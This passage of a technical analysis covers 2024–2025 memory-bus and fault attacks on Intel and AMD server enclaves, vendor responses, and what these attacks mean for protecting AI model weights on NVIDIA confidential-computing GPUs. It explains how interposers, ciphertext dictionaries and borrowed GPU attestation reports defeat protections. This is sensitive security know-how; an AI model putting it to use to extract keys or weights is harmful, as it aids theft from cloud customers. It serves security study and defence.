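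The boundary is also hard to apply when an attack falls between the two routes. Intel's 2019 fix covered its own register, but some voltage regulators on server and gaming boards also accept commands over the system management bus. *PMFault* describes how an attacker could use a server's management interfaces to cause faults in its processor or permanently damage it. Intel's reason for excluding VoltPillager does not apply to an attack that does not require opening the case. However, Intel cannot fix this path with microcode for its own register, because the path belongs to the motherboard's maker.

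The distinction between hardware and software attacks does not help a customer if both expose the same secret. In 2021, researchers needed wires to obtain the root of a Zen 3 processor's signing keys, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how to extract it with software alone. Excluding hardware attacks gave customers no protection against the software route, and reports forged through either route would look identical.

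Enclaves that must still run on a host's hardware have to be defended in their code. On the attack's website, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021) considered a microcode fix or a resistant new processor generation unlikely, and advised customers who distrust their cloud provider to run computations redundantly. For example, a program can verify an RSA signature before releasing it, with little extra computation. Protecting the rest of the code is much harder. Murdock and colleagues counted 203 multiplications in the supporting code of one minimal enclave built with Microsoft's tools, before the developer had added anything, and expected protection to substantially slow programs that multiply constantly, such as machine learning.

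## Attacks on the memory bus of a running server

Attacks on the memory bus target the encrypted data that travels between the processor and the memory modules, whereas a glitch makes the processor itself calculate wrongly. Researchers published four attacks on this link in server TEEs between December 2024 and October 2025. BadRAM and Battering RAM redirect memory accesses, which lets a host copy or replace ciphertext it should not be able to reach. WireTap and TEE.fail only record ciphertext, but both extracted keys that Intel's attestation depends on.

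### What repeated ciphertexts reveal

Those keys make ECDSA signatures, so an attacker who learns k, the secret number behind one signature, can calculate the private key. To sign, a program multiplies a public point G on an elliptic curve by k. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, show why a common way of doing this is vulnerable. The program cuts k into digits of w bits, fills a table T with small multiples of G, and for each digit calculates

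Q(new) = 2ʷ · Q + T[digit]

where Q starts at zero.

If w = 2 and k = 219, which is 11 01 10 11 in binary, the table holds 0·G, 1·G, 2·G and 3·G, and the digits are 3, 1, 2 and 3. Q becomes 3·G, then 13·G, then 54·G and finally 219·G.

A program that isn't constant-time would read only the table entry it needs, and the host could tell from the cache which entry that was. A constant-time program reads all four entries at every step, uses masks to keep the right one, and writes it to the same working location, R. Its instructions, memory addresses and running time are the same for every k, but the value in R has to depend on the digit for the result to be correct. With deterministic encryption, a device on the bus might record the following ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters.

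| Step | Digit of k | Value in R | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3·G | A7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1·G | 3C |
| 3 | 2 | 2·G | 90 |
| 4 | 3 | 3·G | A7 |

The first and last ciphertexts match, so the first and last digits are equal, and the other two digits differ from them and from each other. That leaves 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of the 256 possible values of k. An observer who also knows which ciphertext each table entry produces at that address can read off the digits 3, 1, 2, 3.

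The observer never learns the memory encryption key. A 16-byte block can hold 2¹²⁸ different values, but this program writes only four different points to R, all multiples of a public point. A real k has about 256 bits, so the program would take more steps, but the dictionary would not necessarily be much larger.

CIPHERLEAKS exploited the same weakness from the hypervisor to attack constant-time code. In the SGX design of Gueron (2016), the second A7 would have been a different value because a counter changed with every write.

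### BadRAM

When a computer starts, it reads the size of each memory module from a small chip on the module, called the SPD chip. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when an attacker changes the recorded size so that the module appears larger than it is.

If a memory module with eight storage cells, numbered 000 to 111 in binary, reports that it has sixteen, the processor will also use the addresses 1000 to 1111. The module ignores the extra digit, so 1011 becomes an alias of 0011, meaning that both addresses lead to the same cell. SEV-SNP's ownership table cannot prevent attacks that use aliases, because it records owners by address. If 0011 belongs to a guest and 1011 to the host, the host can write to 1011, pass the ownership check and overwrite the guest's ciphertext. It can also save old ciphertext and restore it later, a replay attack that the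 table is meant to prevent.

Wilke (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis that an attacker who had brief access to a memory module once, and controlled the host's software afterwards, could forge SEV-SNP attestation. The equipment for this attack costs about $10, according to SecurityWeek.

Some machines can be attacked without physical access because certain manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked, for example so that gamers can control the coloured lights on their memory modules. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that an attacker with root privileges could then carry out the whole attack in software. A compromised BIOS, the firmware that sets up the memory, could do the same.

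Trusted firmware for Intel's current server TEEs, TDX and server SGX, already checked for memory aliases at boot, according to *Rogue Memory*, a web page about the attack. Intel introduced such a check in 2021 to replace a protection it lost when it dropped the counters. After BadRAM, AMD released firmware that validates the SPD data at boot. AMD's bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (AMD-SB-3015), rates the problem as medium severity and lists loss of integrity as its potential effect.

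### Battering RAM

A boot-time check for memory aliases works only if the memory behaves the same way afterwards. Four of the six BadRAM researchers, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, built an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module. It passes signals through unchanged while the machine starts, so the firmware finds no aliases. Later, "with just a flip of a switch", as the researchers told The Hacker News (2025), it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

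KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros and that the attacker needs limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The interposer works with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers published all the technical information needed to build it.

The attack did more damage on Intel's machines. By Intel's description, it gave the researchers "arbitrary read/write access" to memory that SGX protects. This is partly because SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key and relies on access control to keep them apart (Johnson et al., 2021). Ciphertext from one enclave can therefore decrypt correctly in another if it is placed at the right address. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each guest its own key, but an attacker can still replay a guest's own old data. AMD acknowledged a potential loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

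### WireTap and TEE.fail

Recording a memory bus used to be expensive. Lee, Jung and colleagues did it in 2020 to attack the older SGX design, as described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The counters in that design prevented them from building a dictionary of ciphertexts, so they deduced secrets using only the pattern of memory addresses, which travel unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues estimate that the set-up cost around $170,000.

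In September 2025, WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, showed that the method had become cheaper on servers and could extract more. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM devices at $50 to $1,000. With a passive device on a DDR4 bus, the WireTap team built a dictionary like the one above and extracted an ECDSA key that SGX uses for attestation. Anyone with this key can sign a report for any enclave, real or invented. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while reading the data that customers send.

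TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to the DDR5 memory in current servers. The researchers targeted a fifth-generation Intel Xeon system and an AMD Zen 5 system. They spent less than $1,000, mostly on secondhand equipment, and say hobbyists could do the same.

The attack required control of the host's software as well as physical access. The device could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 before it will activate TDX or SGX on such a server. The researchers therefore changed the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through the observed channel and to control when the victim ran. The company that operates the server can arrange both kinds of access. A repair technician who can open the case usually has no administrator rights, and an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor usually cannot reach the board.

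On the Intel machine, the researchers obtained the Provisioning Certification Key by recording a single signing operation. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and relying parties' trust in both SGX and TDX reports depends on it. The machine's attestation status was "UpToDate", the status a relying party sees when a machine is missing no updates. With the key, the researchers could sign SGX or TDX reports for code running without TEE protection, on any processor. They then used forged TDX evidence to pass checks in systems that also attest a GPU.

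The researchers tested the consequences on two blockchain services. BuilderNet uses TDX to stop the companies that assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions from exploiting what they see, but a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Secret, a network for private contracts, keeps a master key in an SGX enclave on every validating machine. The researchers obtained this key by recording the application's own private key rather than the attestation key, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have prevented the attack.

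On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP guest. They told The Hacker News (2025) that OpenSSL's code was constant-time and Ciphertext Hiding was on. Ciphertext Hiding only stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, which still crosses the memory bus.

The result on AMD was narrower than on Intel. *TEE Anchor* points out that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe their use. AMD's attestation reports come from the Secure Processor instead. On AMD, the TEE.fail attack extracted a key that belonged to a guest, which did not let the attacker impersonate other AMD machines.

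| Attack | Equipment | Physical access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | About $10 | Brief access to a memory module, or none if its SPD chip is unlocked | Replayed ciphertext and forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | A device on a DDR4 module | Read and write access to server SGX memory; confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP guests |
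| WireTap, September 2025 | Up to $1,000 | A device on a DDR4 module | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | A device on a DDR5 module | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation; a guest's signing key on SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding |

When TEE.fail was published, there was no evidence that attackers had used its method, according to The Hacker News. A victim might not find such evidence, because a device that only records data doesn't change it.

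### What Intel and AMD answered

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM together, saying that its AES-XTS encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, and that it therefore "does not plan to issue a CVE". By this reasoning, a CVE is for a failure to provide protection that Intel claimed, and Intel had disclaimed this protection for server SGX in 2021. Customers who track risks by CVE number will find no entry from Intel for either attack, although the attacks can expose the keys used to verify that a machine is genuine.

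Intel suggested one measure, its cryptographic integrity mode, and only for "alias-based attacks" such as Battering RAM. The mode's MAC depends on the address, so the check fails if an interposer delivers ciphertext from a different address. But the check still accepts old data replayed with its old MAC. It also doesn't stop WireTap or TEE.fail, which record ciphertext without altering it.

Intel offers the mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to third-generation Xeon, so owners of the machines that Battering RAM broke would have to buy new ones to get the protection Intel recommends against it. The newer processors store the MAC in the memory's error-correcting bits. This adds no memory traffic but leaves fewer bits for correcting ordinary faults, and Intel acknowledges in its April 2026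 paper that reliability suffers.

In its announcement on TEE.fail, dated 28 October 2025, Intel said that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". But that statement was about SGX, and the announcement listed the affected processors without mentioning TDX, which the researchers had also broken. SGX and TDX use the same kind of memory encryption and so share its limits, but TDX customers had to infer this themselves. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues had listed bus probing among the attacks that TDX's threat model covers. They did not speak for Intel, so their summary cannot prove that Intel narrowed a promise, but it does show that careful outside readers had not understood the SGX exclusion as applying to TDX. Intel set out the limits for both products in a paper in November 2025.

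AMD answered with two bulletins. In the one on memory aliasing, AMD-SB-3024, AMD placed the attack outside SEV-SNP's published threat model and ruled out mitigations. The bulletin never names the attack, and its acknowledgements are confusing because AMD credits six researchers, the same six who wrote BadRAM, while Intel credits only four of them for Battering RAM.

Despite the names it credits, the bulletin is about Battering RAM, and AMD did not refuse to fix BadRAM. AMD published the bulletin on 30 September 2025, and SecurityWeek reported that both vendors issued their advisories on the day the Battering RAM research appeared. AMD had already issued a separate bulletin for BadRAM, AMD-SB-3015, and a firmware fix nine months earlier. AMD probably credited the larger team because the new attack builds on the older one.

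AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail in AMD-SB-3040 and cited the same table from its 2020 white paper. However, the table fits Battering RAM much better than TEE.fail.

### Why AMD repaired BadRAM and not Battering RAM

Both aliasing attacks give a hostile host the same power over an SEV-SNP guest's ciphertext, and the researchers tampered with the server's memory hardware in both. AMD wrote firmware to counter one attack but declined to act on the other.

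AMD can justify treating BadRAM and Battering RAM differently because they require different access. SEV-SNP's threat model treats the hypervisor and the host's boot firmware as malicious. An attacker who controls that software can carry out BadRAM without touching the machine if the SPD chip is unlocked or the BIOS is compromised, so the attack falls within the threat model. Battering RAM always requires a foreign device on the memory bus of a running machine, and AMD had excluded active attacks on that bus in 2020.

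Whether a fix was possible explains the difference equally well. A memory module modified for BadRAM reports the same false size from the moment the machine starts, so a single check at boot can detect it. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until after that check, and the attacker could switch it back to normal before any later check. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that memory attacks generally require less of the attacker than glitching does, and that AMD has "selectively introduced mitigations" for some of them.

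Both explanations predict AMD's response to these two attacks, so that response doesn't show which is correct. AMD also called the attack on the Secure Processor's firmware out of scope, but repaired it anyway. This is better evidence that AMD decides scope by the type of attack and makes repairs where an update can fix the problem.

For a customer, whether an attack is fixed matters more than how the vendor classifies it. Since the BadRAM fix, an SEV-SNP attestation report can record that the alias check ran. A machine with a Battering RAM interposer would produce the same accurate record, so a customer can't use it to rule out an interposer.

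### Whether physical access belongs in the threat model

Schneier rejected the vendors' position, calling physical access "exactly the threat model" that secure enclaves are supposed to address. In his view, a TEE is valuable because it separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. If the provider can defeat the maker's security with a cheap device, the customer has to trust the provider again. De Meulemeester and colleagues summarize the sales pitch for TEEs as "TEEs lock out the cloud provider".

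Intel replied to the 2025 attacks that relying parties should "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". This assumes that the chip keeps out hostile software while the data centre's guards and locked cages keep out people with interposers. *TEE Anchor* accepts relying on the data centre's physical security as an interim measure, since an attacker must reach a machine to install a device on it.

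The strength of this answer depends on the attacker. Someone who takes over a hypervisor from another country has no access to the board, so excluding physical attacks does the customer no harm. A dishonest employee with administrator rights still has to get past the guards, and a well-run company can keep people with those rights out of the server hall. But if the company itself wants the data, or a government can compel it to hand the data over, the attacker controls the guards. The vendors' answer gives the customer no protection from the provider in this case, which is where the customer most needs it.

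Some operators have no guards. Chuang and colleagues found that many blockchain projects let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as it passes attestation. These projects adopted TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the operators, but the vendors never offered that guarantee. The researchers had a budget of under $1,000, although some of the projects had dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises that required costly equipment.

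Guarding data centres does not contain the damage for Intel servers either, because an attacker can buy a server and extract its attestation key, as with AMD's Secure Processor. A relying party can counter this only with evidence of where a machine is or who owns it.

Several readers of Schneier's post defended the vendors. Rob Stubbs argued that the main benefits of TEEs are protection against malicious code on the same machine and proof of which code is running. He wrote that a processor can hardly defend an entire server against physical threats, and that customers who need such protection should look to the tamper-resistant casings of hardware security modules, the sealed devices that banks and others use to store keys. Another reader considered soldered memory, which is harder to intercept, but noted that a remote customer has no reasonable way to verify that a server has it.

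The vendors are right that their technical papers exclude most of these attacks, with the exceptions already described, but the critics are also right about what customers hear. Cloud operators want to tell customers that they need not trust the operator, but an operator can honestly say that only if it also states who has access to the motherboard.

### The price of restoring freshness

The vendors also argue that counters add too much overhead. The first SGX engine protected 128 MB, and each additional level of counters would have multiplied that by eight. Chuang and colleagues say server TEEs aim to support 1 TB, which is 8,192 times as much. Four more levels would multiply the protected memory by only 4,096, so the engine would need five, each adding more values to fetch and check.

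More storage on the chip would shorten the integrity tree, but the amount of protected memory grows only in proportion to that storage. Intel instead removed the tree from its servers. According to *SecScale*, it also withdrew the older design that used the tree from its eleventh- and twelfth-generation consumer processors.

A defence with less overhead may be enough against an attacker who only records traffic. The encryption needs a value for each block that changes with every write, so that the ciphertext changes too, but it doesn't need a tree to prove that the value is the latest. Developers can imitate this in software, as they can against a hypervisor that reads ciphertext. One of Schneier's readers quotes a suggestion from TEE.fail to place a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, beside every 64 bits of data. The two A7s in the example above would then differ. But each 16-byte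 block would hold only eight bytes of data, so the protected data would take up twice the memory. The developers of a cryptographic library might accept that for its most sensitive values.

Better protection requires new processors, and the vendors have announced little. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot update the memory encryption engine of current processors through microcode. Intel's April 2026 paper describes three encryption schemes for its products, none of which provides freshness, and says only that future implementations "may support additional encryption modes". AMD could point to Ciphertext Hiding on Zen 5 when it responded to the hypervisor's ciphertext attacks, but its bulletin on TEE.fail mentions no current or planned processor that resists the attack. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026", and Chuang and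 colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain viable for the foreseeable future.

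## What the exclusions add up to in a GPU system holding model weights

The bus attacks of 2025 targeted server processors, but they also affect GPUs, because a GPU TEE works only when attached to a CVM. An owner who puts model weights on a rented GPU server therefore relies on claims from Intel or AMD about the processor and from NVIDIA about the GPU. Each company describes only its own product, so the owner has to work out which attacks the combination resists.

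### The path of the weights

The weight file starts out encrypted on a disk that the host controls. The host can copy the file but cannot decrypt it without the key.

The owner then decides whether to release the key. Intel describes the TEEs on the processor and the GPU as independent, so a customer needs evidence from two attestation services. Intel and NVIDIA have combined these services into one. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes a test on early-access Google Cloud servers with TDX processors and NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU. The core attestation steps worked as expected.

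Once the CVM has the key, it decrypts the weights in the server's memory, where only Intel's or AMD's encryption protects them. It then encrypts them under a different key and sends them to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and plug-in devices. If the model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs hold parts of it and exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.

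Weights can also move from the GPU back to the CVM, because NVIDIA's unified memory feature transfers data between them as programs need it. NVIDIA encrypts these transfers in confidential mode, but once the weights are back in the CVM, they again depend on the processor's memory encryption.

| Step | Whose promise applies | What the promise excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file on the host's disk | None from a chip maker; the owner relies on the cipher | Theft of the key |
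| Key release | Intel or AMD for the CVM's report, NVIDIA for the GPU's | Intel excludes the bus attacks that exposed its attestation keys |
| Decryption in the CVM's memory | Intel or AMD | Devices on the memory bus; most side channels |
| Transfer over PCIe | NVIDIA | Denial of service; some control data and timing stay visible |
| Storage in GPU memory | NVIDIA | Sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU package |
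| Transfer between GPUs | NVIDIA | Hopper's links carry unencrypted data |

### The weakest component

The system resists an attack only if every component it relies on does. A device on the memory bus cannot read anything inside the GPU, but the key and the weights pass through the processor's memory first, where the device can attack them. Similarly, AMD's page-ownership checks do not protect weights that cross an unencrypted link between two GPUs.

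| Attacker | Processor and its memory | GPU and its links | Does the system claim to resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor | Claimed for TDX and SEV-SNP, except most side channels | Claimed | Yes, except most side channels |
| Device on the PCIe bus | Not exposed | Claimed | Yes |
| Device on the memory bus | Excluded | Not exposed | No |
| Device on NVLink, Hopper | Not exposed | No encryption | No |
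| Someone who opens the GPU package | Not exposed | Excluded | No |

The rule applies only to components that handle the key or the decrypted weights. A hostile disk or network card receives only ciphertext, so the weights' owner doesn't have to trust it. The rule also describes only what makers claim, not how difficult an attack is. A component may withstand an attack that its maker excludes, but if it fails, the maker has broken no promise and might not fix the flaw.

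*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's system by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives a further reason to worry about the processor. The CVM has the privileges to configure the GPU, so a compromise of the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection.

AMD assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor for the original SEV, so a system that relies on it does not claim to resist a malicious hypervisor, even though the attached GPU might. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, July 2023) states that AMD processors must support SEV-SNP. In the August 2025 edition of NVIDIA's white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur require only SEV and recommend SEV-SNP, although they write elsewhere in it that the system relies on SEV-SNP or TDX. Owners of model weights should treat SEV-SNP as a requirement.

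### NVIDIA's goals and the CPU vendors' exclusions

Nertney and Mandakolathur set three goals for confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs. The first two are that the host should not be able to read or alter a virtual machine's code and data. The third is protection against basic physical attacks, so that interposers on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or code".

Nertney and Mandakolathur list basic physical attacks, replay and data rollback as in scope, and exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. They don't define the line between basic and sophisticated attacks, but they give an interposer as an example of a basic one. WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all used interposers on DDR memory. Intel and AMD exclude those attacks, however simple they are.

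NVIDIA can meet the goal on PCIe, because it controls the encryption there. It uses AES-GCM, which produces the ciphertext

C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

where P is the message, K is the session key, IV is a value that changes with every message, and S is a stream of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender and the receiver each count messages separately, which lets the receiver detect a replay.

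The scheme depends on never using the same IV twice under one key. If the driver reused one, an observer could combine the two ciphertexts to get P₁ ⊕ P₂ and, knowing one message, work out the other. The driver avoids this by replacing the key before the IVs run out, in the modes that support replacement. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) says that Hopper's eight-GPU mode and Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, did not support it. In the eight-GPU mode, transfers fail and the application crashes once the IVs run out, which is safer than reusing one. NVIDIA also warns that someone with physical or administrator access could collect ciphertext in that mode and try to break it. Owners can get new keys by restarting the CVM.

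NVIDIA has no comparable control on the DDR bus. The processor encrypts data there deterministically, and neither Intel nor AMD claims to protect against replay by an attacker on the bus.

Most readers would take the third goal to cover the server's main memory, because the first two goals are about code and data "in the VM instance", much of which is in that memory. A more generous reading is that "DDR memory" means memory chips on the graphics card. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 has such chips outside the GPU package, and according to the release notes, the GPU encrypts its traffic with them.

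NVIDIA may have had some basis for the goal, because AMD did not withdraw its 2021 claim about snooping on the memory interface until it responded to TEE.fail, about eleven weeks after Nertney and Mandakolathur published their edition. Intel's position offered less support, because Intel had already disclaimed most such protection for server SGX.

NVIDIA's goal goes further than the claims of the companies it relies on, as Microsoft's and Fortanix's statements about SGX did. NVIDIA withdrew nothing in this edition, so it has not narrowed its threat model. An owner cannot use the goal to hold Intel or AMD responsible for a memory-bus attack, and should check whether later editions still contain it.

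### A GPU report from another machine

TEE.fail showed that a system can pass GPU attestation even when its processor's attestation is forged. Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX reports to attack two applications built on dstack, a software kit from the blockchain company Phala Network for running applications in TDX. One application hosts programming notebooks, and the other provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran outside any TEE.

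The researchers did not need to break the GPU for this attack, which SecurityWeek describes as a way to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it were their own. This worked because NVIDIA's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine, as Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

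In normal use, the CVM's software provides the missing connection by asking the GPU for a report, checking it, and sending work to that same GPU. The relying party knows the software did this because the CVM's report contains a measurement of that software. If the attacker forges the CVM's report, the relying party still has a valid GPU report but has no evidence of what the GPU is connected to. A fresh random number doesn't solve this, because a genuine GPU elsewhere can sign that number too.

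An owner who checks both the processor's and the GPU's reports has less assurance than it seems. The GPU's report proves that a genuine GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere, but the owner still relies on the processor's report to know that the weights will go to that GPU. A combined attestation service makes both checks easier but doesn't remove this reliance.

NVIDIA could bind the GPU's report to a virtual machine, which would stop attackers from borrowing a report. But an attacker with forged TDX reports could probably connect a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and get a correctly bound report. The weights would still pass through memory the host can read before they reached the GPU. Binding would require the attacker to obtain a GPU, which is an obstacle for some attackers but not for a company that rents out GPUs.

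The researchers demonstrated this only with Intel's attestation. But an attacker can also forge reports for AMD's Milan processors, so an owner should expect the same kind of deception to work with a Milan server.

### What researchers could verify inside NVIDIA's system

NVIDIA has published the source code of some of its drivers, but most of the confidential computing system is closed. Gu, Stephen and colleagues began reconstructing it from patents, talks and experiments in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) continued that work.

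For the 2026 study, the researchers used a server with AMD processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. They added logging to the open parts of the driver and examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host could. They identified six paths that data takes between the CVM and the GPU. Gu and colleagues report in their conference slides that the driver and the GPU derive 44 separate keys to protect these paths.

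The most exposed path carries commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding queue in plaintext, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. The host can therefore see when the driver sends commands and can sometimes infer their type. It could also change the pointers, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information as well.

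The researchers also timed 4,394 memory transfers to and from the control processor during the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. The signal is weak, and it came from small management transfers, not the bulk transfers that carry weights.

The GPU's process for erasing memory has a further weakness. The driver signs its erase commands, so the host cannot alter them, but the signal that reports completion is unprotected, and a host could falsify it. The researchers did not show that falsifying it leaves a previous tenant's data readable. As a second safeguard, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it.

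NVIDIA also blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers. The researchers read about 4.2 million positions in the register space of an H100 in confidential mode, and 1,042 of them still returned something other than zero or an error. NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are harmless. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

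Model weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed, so the researchers could not confirm that it encrypts every transfer. For weights, this is the most important gap in their results. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and call encryption routines, which fits NVIDIA's description, but they rated both the confidentiality and the integrity of this path as unknown. One of their slides states that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". Experiments support the claim about context, but the claim that bulk data is secure rests, for weights, mainly on NVIDIA's word.

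The study is also limited to one GPU model and two driver versions, and the server did not support several GPUs in one CVM at the time. A later driver may have closed some of the gaps or opened others. But the findings don't suggest that the PCIe transfer is the easiest place to steal weights. Before NVIDIA encrypted PCIe traffic, other researchers had reconstructed neural networks by recording memory and PCIe buses, and Gu and colleagues consider such attacks harder now.

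### GPU memory and the links between GPUs

Once the weights are in an H100, they are in plaintext. The GPU's memory chips are in the same package as its processor. Gu and colleagues explain in the 2025 study that NVIDIA protects this memory with access control but does not encrypt it. A firewall keeps the host out of a protected region, which can occupy about 90 per cent of the memory.

Against someone with an interposer, the H100's memory protection is probably stronger than the encrypted memory of a CVM, even though it sounds weaker. To reach the H100's memory, the attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections inside it, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes that attack from its threat model, but this exclusion matters much less in practice than the CPU vendors' exclusion of interposers.

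The links between GPUs are more exposed. The H100s in the 2026 study had 80 GB of memory each, so a 400 GB model needs at least five. On Hopper, an owner can use several GPUs confidentially only in Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one CVM. The CVM encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPUs, but the GPUs send data to each other over NVLink in plaintext.

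How much this exposes depends on the software that loads the model. If the CVM sends each GPU its own share of the model, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results. If one GPU receives the weights and copies them to the others, the weights cross the link unencrypted. The owner may not know which happens without studying the software.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic and calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". The reply gives three reasons an attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it may be hard to buy. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. The modification might also disturb the signals enough for the customer to notice slower or corrupted results.

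TEE.fail is a reason for caution about the first point, because Chuang and colleagues recorded DDR5 traffic with outdated analysers that were not designed for it. The second point is stronger, because memory modules plug into slots, where an interposer fits easily, while the NVLink wiring is part of the board. Tapping NVLink is therefore probably harder than recording a memory bus, but an attacker who manages it has no encryption to overcome.

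NVIDIA designed Blackwell to encrypt NVLink, and the white paper describes a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share a CVM over encrypted links. But in its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA stated that Blackwell supported only one GPU per CVM, a limit it called temporary, so the software did not yet offer this protection. An owner considering Blackwell for its encrypted links needs to check the release notes for the exact driver in use.

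A second planned improvement would let the GPU read the CVM's private memory directly, with hardware encryption on the PCIe link. This would remove the bounce buffer and the software that encrypts data on its way there, leaving fewer opportunities to forget something. Initial support reached Linux in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues. The improvement does not change how the processor encrypts its memory modules, so an interposer on those modules would be as useful to an attacker as before.

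### What NVIDIA means by a side channel

The "Side-Channel Attacks" section of NVIDIA's white paper is mostly about the baseboard management controller rather than the leaks that Intel and AMD leave to developers. This controller is a small separate computer that lets technicians control a server remotely, and it can normally update firmware, read temperatures and inspect attached devices. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every management path that could reach a tenant's data and leaves only general information about the card's health available. It also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection.

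These protections are useful against a hostile host, but they cover only the GPU. PMFault showed that an attacker can also use a server's management interfaces to disturb the processor's voltage, which NVIDIA's restrictions do not prevent.

Nertney and Mandakolathur do address one conventional side channel. Performance counters on the GPU could reveal what a program is doing, so NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode. But on an AMD server with a pre-Zen 5 processor, the host may still be able to read the processor's counters while the CVM handles the key.

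A developer mode for measuring performance turns the GPU's counters back on. The GPU still encrypts its traffic in this mode, but attestation fails, so a relying party can detect the mode. The owner's software has to perform that attestation, because the driver's safeguard is weaker. The driver normally refuses work until someone marks the GPU as ready, but NVIDIA's release notes list a known issue in which the developer mode sets the mark automatically. Users can also set the mark by hand, so a GPU that accepts work has not necessarily passed attestation.

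NVIDIA's white paper does not mention timing, cache, power or electromagnetic side channels on the GPU, either as in scope or as out of scope, so owners can't tell whether NVIDIA claims to protect against them. Cache attacks pose little danger in practice because they usually need another program on the same GPU, and in these modes a GPU belongs to one CVM at a time. The danger from power measurements is less clear. PowerHooK used them to extract secrets from AMD guests, and NVIDIA does not say which GPU health readings remain available or how often they update.

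### Why the key matters more than the file

Side channels usually leak data slowly, and weight files are huge. Suppose that a host can extract 1,000 bits a second from a CVM, a rate chosen only for illustration. A 1-terabyte file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so the time needed is

8 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 250 years. The 256-bit key that decrypts the file would take

256 ÷ 1,000 = 0.256 seconds

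or about a quarter of a second. The host already has the encrypted file, so the key is all it needs.

A faster leak would shorten the time needed to copy the weights, but the key would still leak far sooner. In the SNPeek paper, a malicious program inside a guest sent data to the hypervisor at 497 kilobits a second. At that rate, the terabyte of weights would take about six months to leak, long enough for an owner to notice, while the key would take half a millisecond. Even at one bit a second, the host would have the key in under five minutes.

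Storing the encrypted file somewhere else does not help much, because the owner would then have to send the weights to the CVM over an encrypted connection that passes through the host. The host could record all the traffic and wait for the connection's key to leak.

Real attacks don't extract arbitrary data at a steady rate, and an attacker whose device only records the memory bus would have trouble recovering either the weights or the file key. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, so to build a dictionary for an address, the attacker would need to know the ciphertext of every likely combination of eight weights there. The file key looks random, so guessing it is infeasible.

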